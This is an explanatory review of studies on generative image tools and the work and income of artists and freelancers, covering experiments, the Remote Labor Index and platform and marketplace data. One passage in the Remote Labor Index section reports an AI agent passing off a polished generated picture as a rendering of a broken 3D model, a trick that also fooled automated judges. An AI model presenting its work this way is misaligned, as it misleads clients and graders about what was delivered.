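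The paper also reports that people with Midjourney produced fewer and less varied ideas than people without help, but the evidence for this is weak. Its statistical model gives a 76% probability that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches, compared with 98% for image search. The drop in originality is clearer but small: on average, 83% of the other participants had not drawn the same type of character as someone using Midjourney, compared with 86% for someone without help. The experiment used Midjourney V4, which is several generations out of date, and artists can direct current tools much more precisely, so the results are most useful as a warning about how people work with early suggestions.

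Ju and Aral measured variety across a much larger group. They scored how far each advert's wording was from the average for its group. The score was 0.09 lower with an AI partner, from a baseline of about 0.30. Teams that left more of the writing to the AI produced better but less varied text. The measure covered only words, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pictures became more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, found the same pattern in short stories.

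Zhou and Lee found that after artists on the sharing site adopted AI, the subjects of their most novel works became more novel, while those of their average work became less so. A follow-up by Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, used data on 31,076 creators from August 2021 to December 2023 and matched adopters with similar artists who didn't use AI. The researchers represented each work's subject as a point on a map of ideas and counted the works at the outer edge, which were the least like any others.

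After Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in late 2022, artists who adopted AI image tools made more unusual pictures in total, but these were a smaller share of their output. An artist might, for example, go from 5 unusual pictures out of 100 to 9 out of 300. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that the tools helped artists think of new ideas, beyond letting them make more attempts. The unusual pictures came from a wider group of artists, though. The top tenth of adopters made nearly 35% of them before the tools arrived and about 23% by the end of 2023, while the top tenth of non-adopters stayed above 30%.

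AI can widen the range of pictures while making the typical picture more ordinary. A studio that generates 300 monster designs benefits from the wider range only if someone has the time and judgment to find the few good ones.

### Paid projects without an artist

All the experiments above kept a person in charge, but *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI can do a whole freelance job by itself. Its 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, included 3D modelling, graphic design, animation, architecture and game development. Each came with a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

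For each project, three trained evaluators compared the AI's files with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so they were cheaper than average.

Of the AI agents' submissions, 46% were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete. Agents drew childlike pictures from basic shapes, delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, and produced views of a house that didn't match each other. Their few successes included logos and adverts, which fits the task-based prediction about single flat pictures.

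The scores have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results from July 2026 of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5, which is about six times the best score when the index launched. Some of the increase comes from the fact that agents now get up to 24 hours per project, professional software such as the 3D program Blender, and a second agent that criticises the work until it approves the result. Models released since then would probably score higher. The index also covers audio, data analysis and web apps, so 15.8% isn't the share of art jobs that AI can do.

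One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a differently cut stone, with a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the Center for AI Safety still called it unprofessional because of its crude prongs. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was untextured and misshapen. A client who wanted only a picture might have been happy, but a builder or a game studio couldn't have used the model.

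Such tricks also fool AI judges. An automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. This is a reason to be cautious about any test of art tools that uses AI grading.

The score could overstate or understate how much work freelancers lose to AI. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do the whole job. For example, Mazeika and colleagues left out work that depends on talking to the client. But they also left out most content writing because AI could already do much of it, and they grade every project as pass or fail. An AI-made ring design that fails because of its prongs might still save a jeweller most of the modelling, and the freelancer would then be paid for two hours instead of ten.

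The Center for AI Safety found that AI models were no less successful on projects that take people longer. Current models finish some digital art in minutes when it would take a person hours, but they still fail at some jobs a professional can do quickly, such as playtesting a game.

### Why faster work doesn't settle hiring

Experiments fix the amount of work in advance. Figma gave every participant three tasks, so its trial can't measure how much more work clients would order if the tool made it cheaper, and artists' total hours depend on that increase. If the 25% gain on the art-sharing site carried over to paid work, clients would have to order 25% more pictures to keep every artist as busy as before.

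People without the tool also face less risk in an experiment than in a market. Figma's control group got the same fee as everyone else, but a freelancer who works by hand can lose clients to one who uses the tool. Product managers, who gained the most speed, may also start making simple screens themselves, just as clients can make their own pictures.

If Ju and Aral's numbers hold, a manager could replace one person in each pair with AI and get about a quarter fewer adverts, or keep both people, give each an AI partner and get about 50% more. The better option depends on how many adverts the company can use.

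## Freelance job platforms before and after image generators

Freelance job platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr record how much work clients order once they have an image tool, which experiments can't measure. A client posts a job with a budget, freelancers bid for it, and the site keeps the post and the freelancer's work history. Most jobs are small. On one large platform that economists have studied, the median client would pay at most $168, and the median post drew 13 bids.

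Freelance platform data should show a fall in demand earlier than payroll data, and probably a larger one. Employers react slowly when demand falls, but a client on a platform only has to stop posting jobs. Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, a post from a company that sells expense-management software, points out that ending a freelance contract involves no severance and no HR process. Freelance work also tends to come as one well-defined task, such as designing a logo, which takes little knowledge of the client's business. A salaried designer also answers emails and goes to meetings, and Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that AI can take over part of a job like that without any change in the employment statistics.

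### Jobs and income on Upwork

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (*Organization Science*, 2024), Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed individual freelancers on Upwork. They downloaded public profiles and work histories in April 2023 and kept people who offered services in a single occupation, which left about 81,000 for the analysis of image tools. Upwork is a side income for most of these people. On average they started a job in 24% of months and earned $230 a month.

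The affected group consists of freelancers in design, image editing and art. The comparison group consists of freelancers in occupations that image tools were unlikely to touch, such as data entry and administration, and it leaves out writers because of ChatGPT. The "after" period begins after April 2022, when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Midjourney followed in July. The equation is

Y = β(Post × T) + controls + α + δ + ε,

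where Y is a freelancer's jobs or income in a given month, Post is 1 in the "after" period and 0 before it, and T is 1 for the affected occupations. The term α captures each freelancer's usual level, δ captures anything that hits all freelancers in the same month, such as a holiday lull, and ε is the unexplained remainder. That leaves β as the extra change for designers and artists. Hui and colleagues ran the same comparison for writers and editors after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

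| Change relative to less affected occupations | Writers and editors, after ChatGPT | Designers and artists, after image tools |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per month | −2.0% | −2.1% |
| Income per month | −5.2% | −5.2% |
| Chance of starting any job in a month | −1.2 points | −1.4 points |
| Jobs per month, if at least one | −4.7% | −1.8% |
| Income per month, if at least one job | −5.1% (not significant) | −2.8% (not significant) |

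The chance of starting a job is the easiest of these to interpret. A fall of 1.4 percentage points from an average of 24% means that about 6% fewer designers and artists found work in a given month. The percentages for jobs and income are less reliable because most of the monthly values are zero. Hui and colleagues transformed these values with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but is defined at zero. With so many zeros, the estimated percentage fall depends on the units, and would be larger if income were counted in cents instead of dollars.

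The estimated fall in income also changes with the method. Without the control variables it is 2.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Hui and colleagues matched designers with similar freelancers in other occupations, it was 4.8%. When they compared designers with the same designers a year earlier, it was about 17%, but that comparison includes no unaffected occupations, so it counts any general decline on Upwork as an effect of AI. The fall in jobs ranged from 1.9% to 4.3% across the same checks. A Poisson model, a standard tool for counts, gave a fall of about 5%, with a margin of error too wide to be useful. The evidence that designers lost some work is therefore better than the evidence on how much income they lost.

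The sample also includes only people who still had an active public profile in April 2023. It leaves out designers who had lost all their clients and closed their accounts by then, so the true loss may be larger.

### Why higher earners lost more

Freelancers who had earned more on Upwork before the tools arrived lost more income afterwards, in both writing and design. The publisher's press release, INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), states that each 1% of extra past earnings brought a further 1.7% drop in monthly income, and the paper gives 3.3% for image services. These figures are easy to misread, because the 3.3% figure, taken literally, implies that a designer who had earned 31% more than a colleague would have lost all their income.

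Past earnings and monthly income are both on the logarithm-like scale, so the coefficient of −0.033 means something much milder. For a designer with past earnings of E dollars, the estimated effect on income is

0.171 − 0.033 × asinh(E), where asinh(E) is close to ln(2E).

The effect is roughly zero for a designer who had earned $100 on the platform, −8% at $1,000 and −16% at $10,000. In a draft, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023) split freelancers at median earnings instead, and image freelancers above the median lost a further 7% of jobs and 14% of income. Higher earners lost more in both versions. Designers with higher success rates, and those whose past jobs had required more skill, also lost more. Hourly rates, the number of past jobs and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge made no significant difference.

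Hui and colleagues offer several explanations. Top freelancers may do the kinds of job that AI replaces most easily. Image tools may help weaker freelancers more, giving clients less reason to pay extra for a strong reputation. Top freelancers also charged more and didn't cut their prices much when a cheap substitute appeared. The data don't include freelancers' use of AI or the prices clients offered, so Hui and colleagues can't separate these explanations. Part of the gap may also arise because a freelancer who finds work only one month in ten has few jobs to lose.

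The finding may not contradict Autor and Thompson's argument that automating simple tasks raises experts' pay, because a high earner on Upwork isn't necessarily an expert in their sense. Hui and colleagues can't tell whether the platform's top freelancers are highly skilled compared with designers elsewhere. Someone who earned $10,000 there from fifty logos was selling single flat pictures, which image tools do best, while an art director at a game studio is paid mostly for judgment.

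### Job posts for design and 3D work

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) examines what clients asked for in 1,386,642 job posts from an unnamed global platform between July 2021 and July 2023. Each post carries skill tags such as "Photoshop" or "Logo Design", and an algorithm grouped the tags that often appear together. The main analysis covers about 1.2 million fixed-payment posts in eight of the resulting categories.

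Job posts for image work, meaning graphic design and 3D modelling, fell by 17% relative to the comparison group in the year from 20 July 2022. The first of the three main image generators (Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2) opened to the public on that date. The comparison group is what the paper calls manual-intensive work, which means data entry, video services and audio services.

Demirci and colleagues estimated the effect in four ways, including a negative binomial model, which suits count data; the Callaway–Sant'Anna method, which allows the effect to vary between groups and over time; and a synthetic method, which builds a weighted mix of comparison jobs that tracked image work closely before the tools arrived.

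| Method | Both categories | Graphic design | 3D modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard difference-in-differences | −17% | −18% | −16% |
| Negative binomial | −12% | −12% | −12% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna | −10% | −17% | −3% (not significant) |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | −16% | −16% | −16% |

ChatGPT came out four months into this period and may have affected the comparison jobs too. When Demirci and colleagues ended the period before ChatGPT's release, the standard estimate was 13%. The version published in *Management Science* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) keeps the 17% figure.

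The paper also reports that after ChatGPT, the remaining jobs in writing, coding and engineering became more complex and better paid, but this result doesn't cover design. Relative to the comparison group, clients' maximum budgets rose by 5.7%, or about $13, the number of skill tags per post rose by 2.2%, and each post drew 8.6% more bids. In an article for Imperial College London, Zhu suspects that AI is replacing the simpler, shorter jobs. If so, the average budget could rise without any job paying more. Suppose a client used to post a $50 editing job and a $400 report every month and now gives the editing to ChatGPT. The average budget rises from $225 to $400, while the total falls from $450 to $400. The same could happen with logos and brand designs, but the paper doesn't test this.

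The 17% drop in posts and the 2% drop in jobs on Upwork measure different things. Clients on the unnamed platform hired someone for as few as a quarter of posts, so some of the missing posts would never have become jobs. The Upwork figure is an average per surviving freelancer on a transformed scale. The fall of about 6% in designers finding work is a better comparison for the 17%.

### How much the comparison group matters

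The 17% average weights every category in every country equally. Audio services, with about 1% of the platform's posts, count as much as data entry, with nearly 9%, and a small country counts as much as the United States. Small categories also have many weeks with no posts in a given country, and those counts can't fall further.

A cruder calculation uses the paper's summary figures to add up posts worldwide. Graphic design and 3D modelling rose from 27.6% of all posts before the image tools to 30.2% afterwards, while the three comparison categories rose from 12.2% to 13.5%. The number of image posts per comparison post therefore fell by only about 1%, from 2.27 to 2.24. Image work could gain share because writing and coding were losing it.

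Image tools may still have had an effect, because the comparison categories are flawed. Data entry includes web scraping and spreadsheet work, some of which ChatGPT could do from late 2022. If data entry lost jobs to AI, comparing image work with it understates any harm to image work. Comparing design with video services makes design look worse, because video's share of posts rose by more than a quarter, perhaps because businesses wanted more short videos. But the total amount of work for artists depends on the total number of posts, and by that measure the 17% is probably too high for the platform as a whole, though it better describes the average country.

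### Slumps, moving clients and mismatched categories

Posts on the platform fell in all these categories, including the ones AI supposedly didn't affect. In the average country, weekly posts for graphic design fell by about 30% after the image tools arrived, and posts for data entry fell by more than 20%. The period starts in July 2021, when many firms were still working remotely because of the pandemic, and ends when most had gone back to the office. Much of the fall in design posts therefore looks like part of a general slump.

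Difference-in-differences removes the effect of a slump only if it hits both groups equally, and design may have suffered more. New businesses buy logos and adverts, and fewer businesses start when borrowing is expensive. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* also mentions the crisis in the games industry as a possible cause. Demirci and colleagues tested for earlier trends by treating January 2022 as the date the image tools arrived, and found no effect. This is good evidence that the gap wasn't already widening, but it can't rule out a downturn that began in mid-2022, when interest rates were rising quickly.

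Three of the four methods show 3D modelling posts falling about as much as graphic design posts. This is suspicious because image generators in 2022 made flat pictures and couldn't deliver a usable 3D file. The category's most frequent tags include AutoCAD, Solidworks and building architecture, so many of its posts probably came from engineers and architects who needed technical models. Some clients may only have wanted a realistic picture of a building, which an image tool could make. Otherwise, something else, such as a weak construction market, must have reduced demand. The Callaway–Sant'Anna estimate of almost no change for 3D work is more consistent with what image generators could do at the time.

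Clients may also have moved to another platform or started paying their designers directly, and neither study can track those who did. Hui and colleagues cite 2017 research which found that freelancers rarely work on several platforms at once and that online and offline hiring don't easily replace each other. Because a general move away from the platform would affect both groups equally, it would look like an effect of AI only if designers' clients were more likely to leave than other clients. This seems plausible for artists with a recognisable style, whose regular clients have a reason to contact them directly and avoid the platform's fees.

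The categories can also hide changes, because Upwork profiles show only what a freelancer offered in April 2023. A designer who had switched to video editing by then counts as a video editor for the whole period, and one who had added video to design isn't in the sample. If the designers who switched were the ones who lost the most work, the measured loss is too small. Demirci and colleagues found some new work in the job posts they studied. According to The Decoder, 903 posts asked for ChatGPT skills, 82% of them in software and web development. Those 903 were less than one post in a thousand, far too few to make up for the losses by mid-2023.

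### Later studies of freelancers

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, looked for gains as well as losses by dividing job posts more finely, into 116 groups of skills. GPT-4o labelled each group as substitutable by language models, complementary to them or unaffected. According to Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, the data cover more than 3 million posts from about a year before ChatGPT's release to a year after it. Total demand for freelancers rose, with growth only in the complementary and unaffected groups. Demand for substitutable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for building chatbots and machine learning systems held steady or grew.

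A study with one broad category for each occupation would miss this pattern, because losses in one part of a category can cancel gains in another. But the labels concern language models, so the results don't apply to illustration. A similar study of image generators would need to separate, for example, portraits, character sheets and repairs to generated art. Posts for repairs would be tagged "graphic design" today, which would hide some of the loss in original work.

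Artists who openly use AI don't seem to earn more for it. *The Dual Impact of AI Use Disclosure* (Hwang and Yang, 2025) used 2024 data on 6,192 creators on Behance, a portfolio site for designers, and on 957 creators and 2,000 other freelancers on Upwork. Creators who mentioned AI tools in their profiles or listings earned less per project and per hour than those who didn't. The gap in project fees remained among creators with similar numbers of followers. Freelancers outside the creative categories who advertised AI skills earned more than their peers.

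Artists who declared that they used AI already had fewer followers and likes than those who didn't, and a computer model rated their work as less attractive, so comparing the two groups doesn't establish that clients punish artists for using AI. About 1.5% of the creators sold both work made with AI and work made without it, and they charged about the same for each. That comparison is fairer because it involves the same people, but it covers only about 110 of them, so it could miss a sizeable difference. Artists who use AI without declaring it count as non-users throughout.

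Art and illustration's share of Upwork posts was still falling in early 2026, according to the OpenAI and Upwork paper on ChatGPT conversations, though growth in other kinds of work could also explain the decline.

### What companies spend on freelancers and AI

Data on company spending can show whether a client stopped using freelance marketplaces or only moved between them, for example from Upwork to Fiverr. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software and employs Stevens as director of applied sciences. The sample is Ramp customers that paid freelance marketplaces in both the first and second quarters of 2022. The paper tracks their payments to seven marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, and to OpenAI and Anthropic until the third quarter of 2025.

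The marketplaces' share of these firms' total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that had paid a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 paid none three years later. *What the jobs report won't show* (Moretti, 2026), an update on Ramp's website, reports that 58.5% of them had stopped by the first quarter of 2026, when the marketplaces' share was 0.10% and the AI companies' share was 5.98%.

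AI spending grew by more than five times as much as freelance spending fell, so most of the increase must have paid for something other than replacements for marketplace freelancers. Many of the 58.5% of firms that stopped using freelancers may have done so regardless of AI, since many businesses hire a freelancer for a one-off job, such as a website for a launch. Comparing that figure with the share of firms that used freelancers in 2017 and had stopped by 2021 would show how much of it is unusual.

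Stevens tried to isolate the effect of AI by comparing firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had barely used them. By late 2025, the share of spending that went to freelancers had fallen by 15 percentage points more at the heaviest users than at the lightest, and the share that went to AI had risen by 0.8 points more. Stevens calculates that for every dollar less the heaviest users spent on freelancers, they spent three cents more on AI. Among the next-heaviest users, the increase was 30 cents.

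The three cents may not mean that AI does the same work at a thirtieth of the price. A start-up might have spent 40% of its budget in early 2022 on a freelance designer for its first product. After the launch, its freelance spending drops to zero, and it buys a few AI subscriptions like everybody else. In Stevens' method this looks like a designer replaced at almost no cost, although AI did none of the designing. The firms with the highest freelance spending in any given quarter are likely to include many in the middle of such a project. The heaviest users' freelance share was significantly higher in late 2021 than in early 2022, so it was already falling before ChatGPT, and Stevens acknowledges that this may be a problem. The later fall was much larger and lasted, but firms finishing one-off projects would produce that pattern too.

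The Ramp data also don't separate artists from other freelancers. A payment to Upwork might be for a logo, a spreadsheet or a mobile app, and a payment to OpenAI might be for pictures or code. A firm that replaced its freelance illustrator with Midjourney would appear to have cut freelance spending without spending anything on AI, because Stevens counts only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's customers may also adopt new software sooner than the average business. Ramp has a commercial interest in publishing attention-grabbing reports from its data, but Stevens cautions that the results don't imply a fall in total demand for workers, since firms may also hire people to set up and run AI systems.

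A reader commenting on Ramp's newsletter objects that freelancers who move from a marketplace to direct payment would look lost in marketplace data. The reader calls marketplaces the bottom of the freelance market and suggests counting 1099s, the tax forms that US firms file for the contractors they pay. Those records would include an illustrator whose best clients have left Upwork and now pay by bank transfer.

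## Markets for commissioned art and stock images

Some marketplaces, unlike Upwork and Fiverr, sell only pictures, and researchers have used their records to track prices and sales as AI images arrived. Two of these studies seem to contradict each other. Revenue rose on a Chinese commission site after an anime image model leaked online, but sales of pictures made without AI fell by more than a quarter on a stock-image site that began to accept AI pictures.

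### A leaked model and a commission site

On 3 October 2022, the American subscription service NovelAI launched an image generator trained on anime pictures. Three days later, hackers stole the model and published it, so anyone could run it at home for free. People in China had previously had little access to image tools because of policy, language and payment restrictions. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) treats the leak as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes one market and leaves a similar one alone.

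Zhang and colleagues collected 197,068 orders posted between January 2022 and February 2023 on Mihuashi, a Chinese site for commissioning art. A client posts a description and a price range, such as 50 to 200 yuan (about $7 to $29), and chooses among the artists who volunteer. The site keeps 5% of the payment. The affected market was tachie, full-body drawings of a standing character, which NovelAI's model drew best. The comparison market was wallpapers, which they judged too elaborate for the model.

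The leak reportedly cut average prices by 64%, raised the number of orders by 121% and raised revenue by 56%. These figures are inconsistent. The average price in this data is revenue divided by orders, so 64% lower prices and 121% more orders would put revenue at 0.36 × 2.21 ≈ 0.80 of its old level, a fall of about 20%.

The cause is that Zhang and colleagues read the coefficients directly as percentages, although the regressions use natural logarithms. A coefficient b means a change of e^b − 1, which is close to b when b is small (0.05 means 5.1%) but not when b is large.

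| Outcome | Coefficient | Published change | Correct change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −0.643 | −64% | −47% |
| Orders | 1.210 | +121% | +235% |
| Revenue | 0.567 | +56% | +76% |

The corrected figures do multiply: 0.526 × 3.353 ≈ 1.763. Prices fell by about half instead of two-thirds, and orders more than tripled.

"Revenue" here is the sum of the lowest price the client offered on each posted order, and artists completed only about a third of those orders. For completed orders, the corrected estimates are a 39% lower price, 223% more orders and 97% more revenue. If each picture took as long as before, artists did more than three times the work for about twice the total earnings. They may have drawn simpler pictures or used the leaked model to work faster, but the data don't include hours or artists' use of AI.

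Zhang and colleagues describe the results as highly significant, with standard errors of around a quadrillionth. The errors are that small because the method can't estimate uncertainty from one affected category and one comparison category. If character art had boomed that autumn for some other reason, such as a popular new game, the estimated effect of the leak would include that boom.

### Who placed the extra orders

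Almost all the growth came from people ordering pictures for personal use. Relative to wallpapers, personal character orders rose about 19-fold and their average price fell by 63%. The rise started from a small base, since the estimates imply that clients had posted only about seven such orders a week before the leak. Commercial orders, which let the client use the picture in a business, rose by 48% and their price fell by 9%.

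Part of the estimated increase in character orders comes from a fall in wallpaper orders, the comparison market. The estimates are +129.5 a week for personal orders and +37.3 for commercial orders, which add up to about 26 more than the estimate of +140.3 for all character orders. Each estimate subtracts the change in wallpaper orders once, so adding the two subtracts it twice, and the gap implies that wallpaper orders fell by about 26 a week. Character orders themselves therefore rose by roughly 114 a week, of which about 103 were personal, while commercial orders hardly grew.

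Much of the price drop probably came from hobbyists with small budgets joining the market, while the commercial clients who had placed most of the earlier orders still offered nearly as much as before. Orders grew proportionally more than prices fell, as the elasticity condition requires for artists' total work to grow. But that condition concerns how clients respond to a lower price, and an influx of low-budget clients lowers the average price even if no artist charges less.

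Hobbyists paid for character portraits even as a free tool for making them appeared. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model met much of this low-end demand, with artists making small corrections. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, based on interviews with 17 people in Chinese commission communities, including Mihuashi's. Clients there often order pictures of characters they invented. They value the artist's effort and the conversation with the artist, and they expect artists to oppose AI publicly.

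This preference also harms artists. Clients who suspect that an artist used AI can challenge them to an *AI duidu*, a bet in which the artist draws a new picture on a livestream and the community votes on whether the disputed one was genuine. The stake can be two to three times the price of the commission. Artists won none of the interviewees' finished cases, and one accused artist later reported cyber-bullying to the police. Shen and colleagues recruited people who had taken part in such disputes, mostly as accusers, so their sample probably overstates how much ordinary clients care about AI and how often artists lose.

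Zhang and colleagues also found that artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the completed orders after it, and they conclude that newcomers with AI tools didn't take over the market. But the data end less than five months after the leak, and new accounts may win little work that quickly on any site where clients look at an artist's record. The share won by new accounts a year earlier would be a useful comparison. The 97% figure also doesn't show how the established artists divided the work. A few dozen who adopted the leaked model could have taken most of the new orders.

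### A stock library that let AI in

Stock images are ready-made pictures that businesses, bloggers and journalists license instead of commissioning their own. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied one of the largest stock marketplaces, which offers nearly half a billion pictures and videos. Buyers pay a monthly subscription that covers a set number of pictures, and every picture costs the same. The artist receives 33% of the price. On a $30 plan for ten pictures, each picture costs $3 and its artist gets about $1.

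In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI pictures if sellers labelled them, and it began doing so six months later. It barred them from content featuring real brands because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam defined a market as the pictures that a narrow search term returns, and compared 1,445 unbranded markets, such as "tennis ball", with 395 branded ones, such as "Starbucks". The AI labels are fairly reliable because the site screens uploads and suspends sellers who hide their use of AI.

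Goldberg's 2026 talk abstract, *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives newer estimates from the same project. They differ from those in the May 2025 draft, and the abstract doesn't explain the revisions. In places, the draft reports logarithmic coefficients as percentages, as the Mihuashi study does. Its widely repeated increases of 78% in images and 39% in sales are such coefficients, and they convert to increases of 119% and 48%. The table uses converted figures for the draft.

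| Change relative to branded markets | 2025 draft | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New images, all | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists, all | +89% | +47% |
| Sales, all | +48% | +82% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

Both versions show a growing market in which artists who don't use AI have a smaller share. The evidence for their losses is stronger than the evidence for overall growth. Goldberg and Lam could see whether a picture had ever sold but not when, so they assumed each sale happened in the month the picture was uploaded. When they spread sales over later months instead, the draft's estimate of total sales growth dropped from 48% to 13%, while the estimated fall in sales of images made without AI stayed at about a third.

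Competition from AI pictures on the site may not have caused the whole loss. In the draft, uploads made without AI fell by 14% in the six months between the announcement and the opening, when hardly any AI pictures were on sale. Artists may have left in anticipation or in protest. Buyers may also have started making their own pictures of tennis balls, which they couldn't easily do for a news photo of a Starbucks. Goldberg and Lam consider this unlikely because the site's buyers want pictures with a clear legal status, but it would produce the same pattern in the data.

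### Search and congestion

Goldberg and Lam use a small model to explain how a larger catalogue can attract buyers and still hurt sellers. Each seller offers one picture, made with or without AI, and enters the market only if expected sales cover the cost. Each buyer who visits the site looks at one random picture and buys it if it suits them. Because buyers like a large catalogue, the share of potential buyers who visit equals the chance that a random picture suits them plus the share of potential sellers who have a picture on the site.

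The simulation has 4,500 potential buyers and 5,000 potential sellers, and a picture made without AI suits a buyer 25% of the time. The picture counts in this table are invented for illustration.

| Case | Pictures without AI | AI pictures | Visitors | Total sales | Sales per seller without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2,000 | 0 | 2,925 | 731 | 0.37 |
| AI pictures suit buyers equally often | 1,500 | 2,000 | 4,275 | 1,069 | 0.31 |
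| AI pictures suit buyers half as often | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,954 | 706 | 0.28 |

When AI pictures are as good as the others, the larger catalogue raises both visitor numbers and total sales by 46%. But the number of pictures rises by 75%, so each seller sells less. When AI pictures suit buyers only half as often, total sales fall slightly despite the extra visitors, because many visits end at a picture nobody wants, an effect economists call congestion.

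The real site resembles the model's case with good AI pictures, since total sales rose and any one picture became less likely to sell. Congestion is probably milder on the site than in the model because buyers can scroll through hundreds of thumbnails and filter out AI images.

### Average income and the artists who left

Every picture has the same price, so sales are a reasonable stand-in for income. Suppose 100 artists working without AI used to sell a total of 1,000 pictures a month. The 2026 estimates imply that 71 artists now sell 720, or 10.1 each instead of 10. Average income per remaining artist is therefore roughly unchanged.

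This average leaves out the 29 artists who stopped uploading pictures made without AI. Sales of such pictures by the original 100 artists as a group fell 28%. Some of the 29 may have switched to AI tools and joined the AI sellers, and others may have moved to another site. The rest lost this source of new income.

The artists who stayed may also have lost sales that the average doesn't show. If the 29 who left had each sold only 5 pictures a month, the 71 who stayed would have sold 12 each before, and their drop to 10.1 would be a loss of 16%. Goldberg thinks the leavers were mostly weaker sellers, and told Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, that "the good ones stay and the bad ones leave". The evidence for this is mixed. The predicted appeal of pictures made without AI rose by only 2%, and sales became more concentrated among their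 sellers. On a standard index, the draft's estimate of that increase is comparable to a market going from seven equal-sized sellers to five. Goldberg and Lam take this as a sign that some of the leavers had held a substantial market share.

The result for average income also depends on which estimates are used. The 2025 draft's main figures imply a 12% fall per remaining artist, and an alternative count model in that draft implies a 19% fall. Even in the 2026 version, the remaining artists each uploaded about 20% more pictures for the same sales, so they earned about 15% less per picture.

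### Niche subjects and pictures of people

According to the draft, niche markets are particularly at risk, but its tables, which split the markets at the median size of 374 pictures, give less clear evidence of this.

| Change relative to branded markets | Smaller markets | Larger markets |
|---|---|---|
| New images, all | +163% | +85% |
| New images made without AI | −13% | −25% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −23% | −38% |
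| Chance that a new image made without AI sells | −7.2 points | −4.2 points |

AI sellers entered niche subjects more heavily than popular ones, and each new picture made without AI became harder to sell there. But total sales fell more in popular subjects, where more artists gave up. Because AI pictures are cheap to make, they seem to have filled niches that nobody had found worth photographing, so much of the new AI work there had little human work to displace. According to the 2026 abstract, artists without AI responded by moving towards niches, while AI pictures clustered around similar content.

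Rules on pictures of people offered artists little protection. Sellers need a signed release for any recognisable person, which Goldberg and Lam think helps human photographers stand out. Uploads of images made without AI fell by 17% in markets for pictures of people and 23% in other markets, but sales of these images fell by almost a third in both.

The sample covers only the early stage of this change. By May 2025, Adobe's stock library held 342 million photographs and about 313 million AI images, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025).

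### Why the two markets look different

The studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Total revenue from posted orders rose by 76% on Mihuashi, and total sales on the stock site rose by 82%. The stock site's labels let Goldberg and Lam count work made without AI separately, which Zhang and colleagues couldn't do. If Mihuashi artists who drew by hand lost orders to artists using the leaked model, total revenue would still have risen.

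There are also reasons to expect artists to do better with commissions than with stock images. A client who wants a picture of a character from their own story can't find it in a catalogue, and will probably ask for changes. A good record helps an artist win such orders, so newcomers take longer to establish themselves. A stock picture of a tennis ball competes with every other picture of a tennis ball, and its buyer may never notice who made it.

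AI's effects also depend on whether sellers can change their prices. On Mihuashi, an artist who works faster can charge less and attract clients who couldn't afford a commission before. Sellers on the stock site can't cut prices, so cheaper production leads to more uploads, and sellers compete to have their images found. They also can't charge extra for work made without AI. Goldberg and Lam doubt that flexible prices would help artists who work without AI much, since cheaper AI pictures would attract more buyers and more expensive ones would attract more AI sellers.

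The same NovelAI model also affected the art-sharing site Pixiv, but the site provides only a partial test because its visitors browse finished pictures. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, compared Pixiv's illustrators with its comic artists, who faced less AI competition because the model couldn't keep a character consistent from panel to panel. In November 2022, AI made about 22% of new illustration posts and 4% of new comic posts. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The drop was 14.3% for illustrators who mostly linked their posts to commercial sites, such as those selling subscriptions.

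Bookmarks, the site's main measure of viewers' interest, fell by about 30% per illustration, and fell most for pictures based on franchises that AI users favoured. Fewer than 0.5% of existing creators adopted AI as their main method. Nearly all the AI posts came from newcomers, who uploaded about 15 pictures a month, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator. These results are much closer to the stock site's than to Mihuashi's, so whether pictures are ready-made seems to matter more than their style. Some viewers may have switched from illustrations to comics, which would exaggerate the gap.

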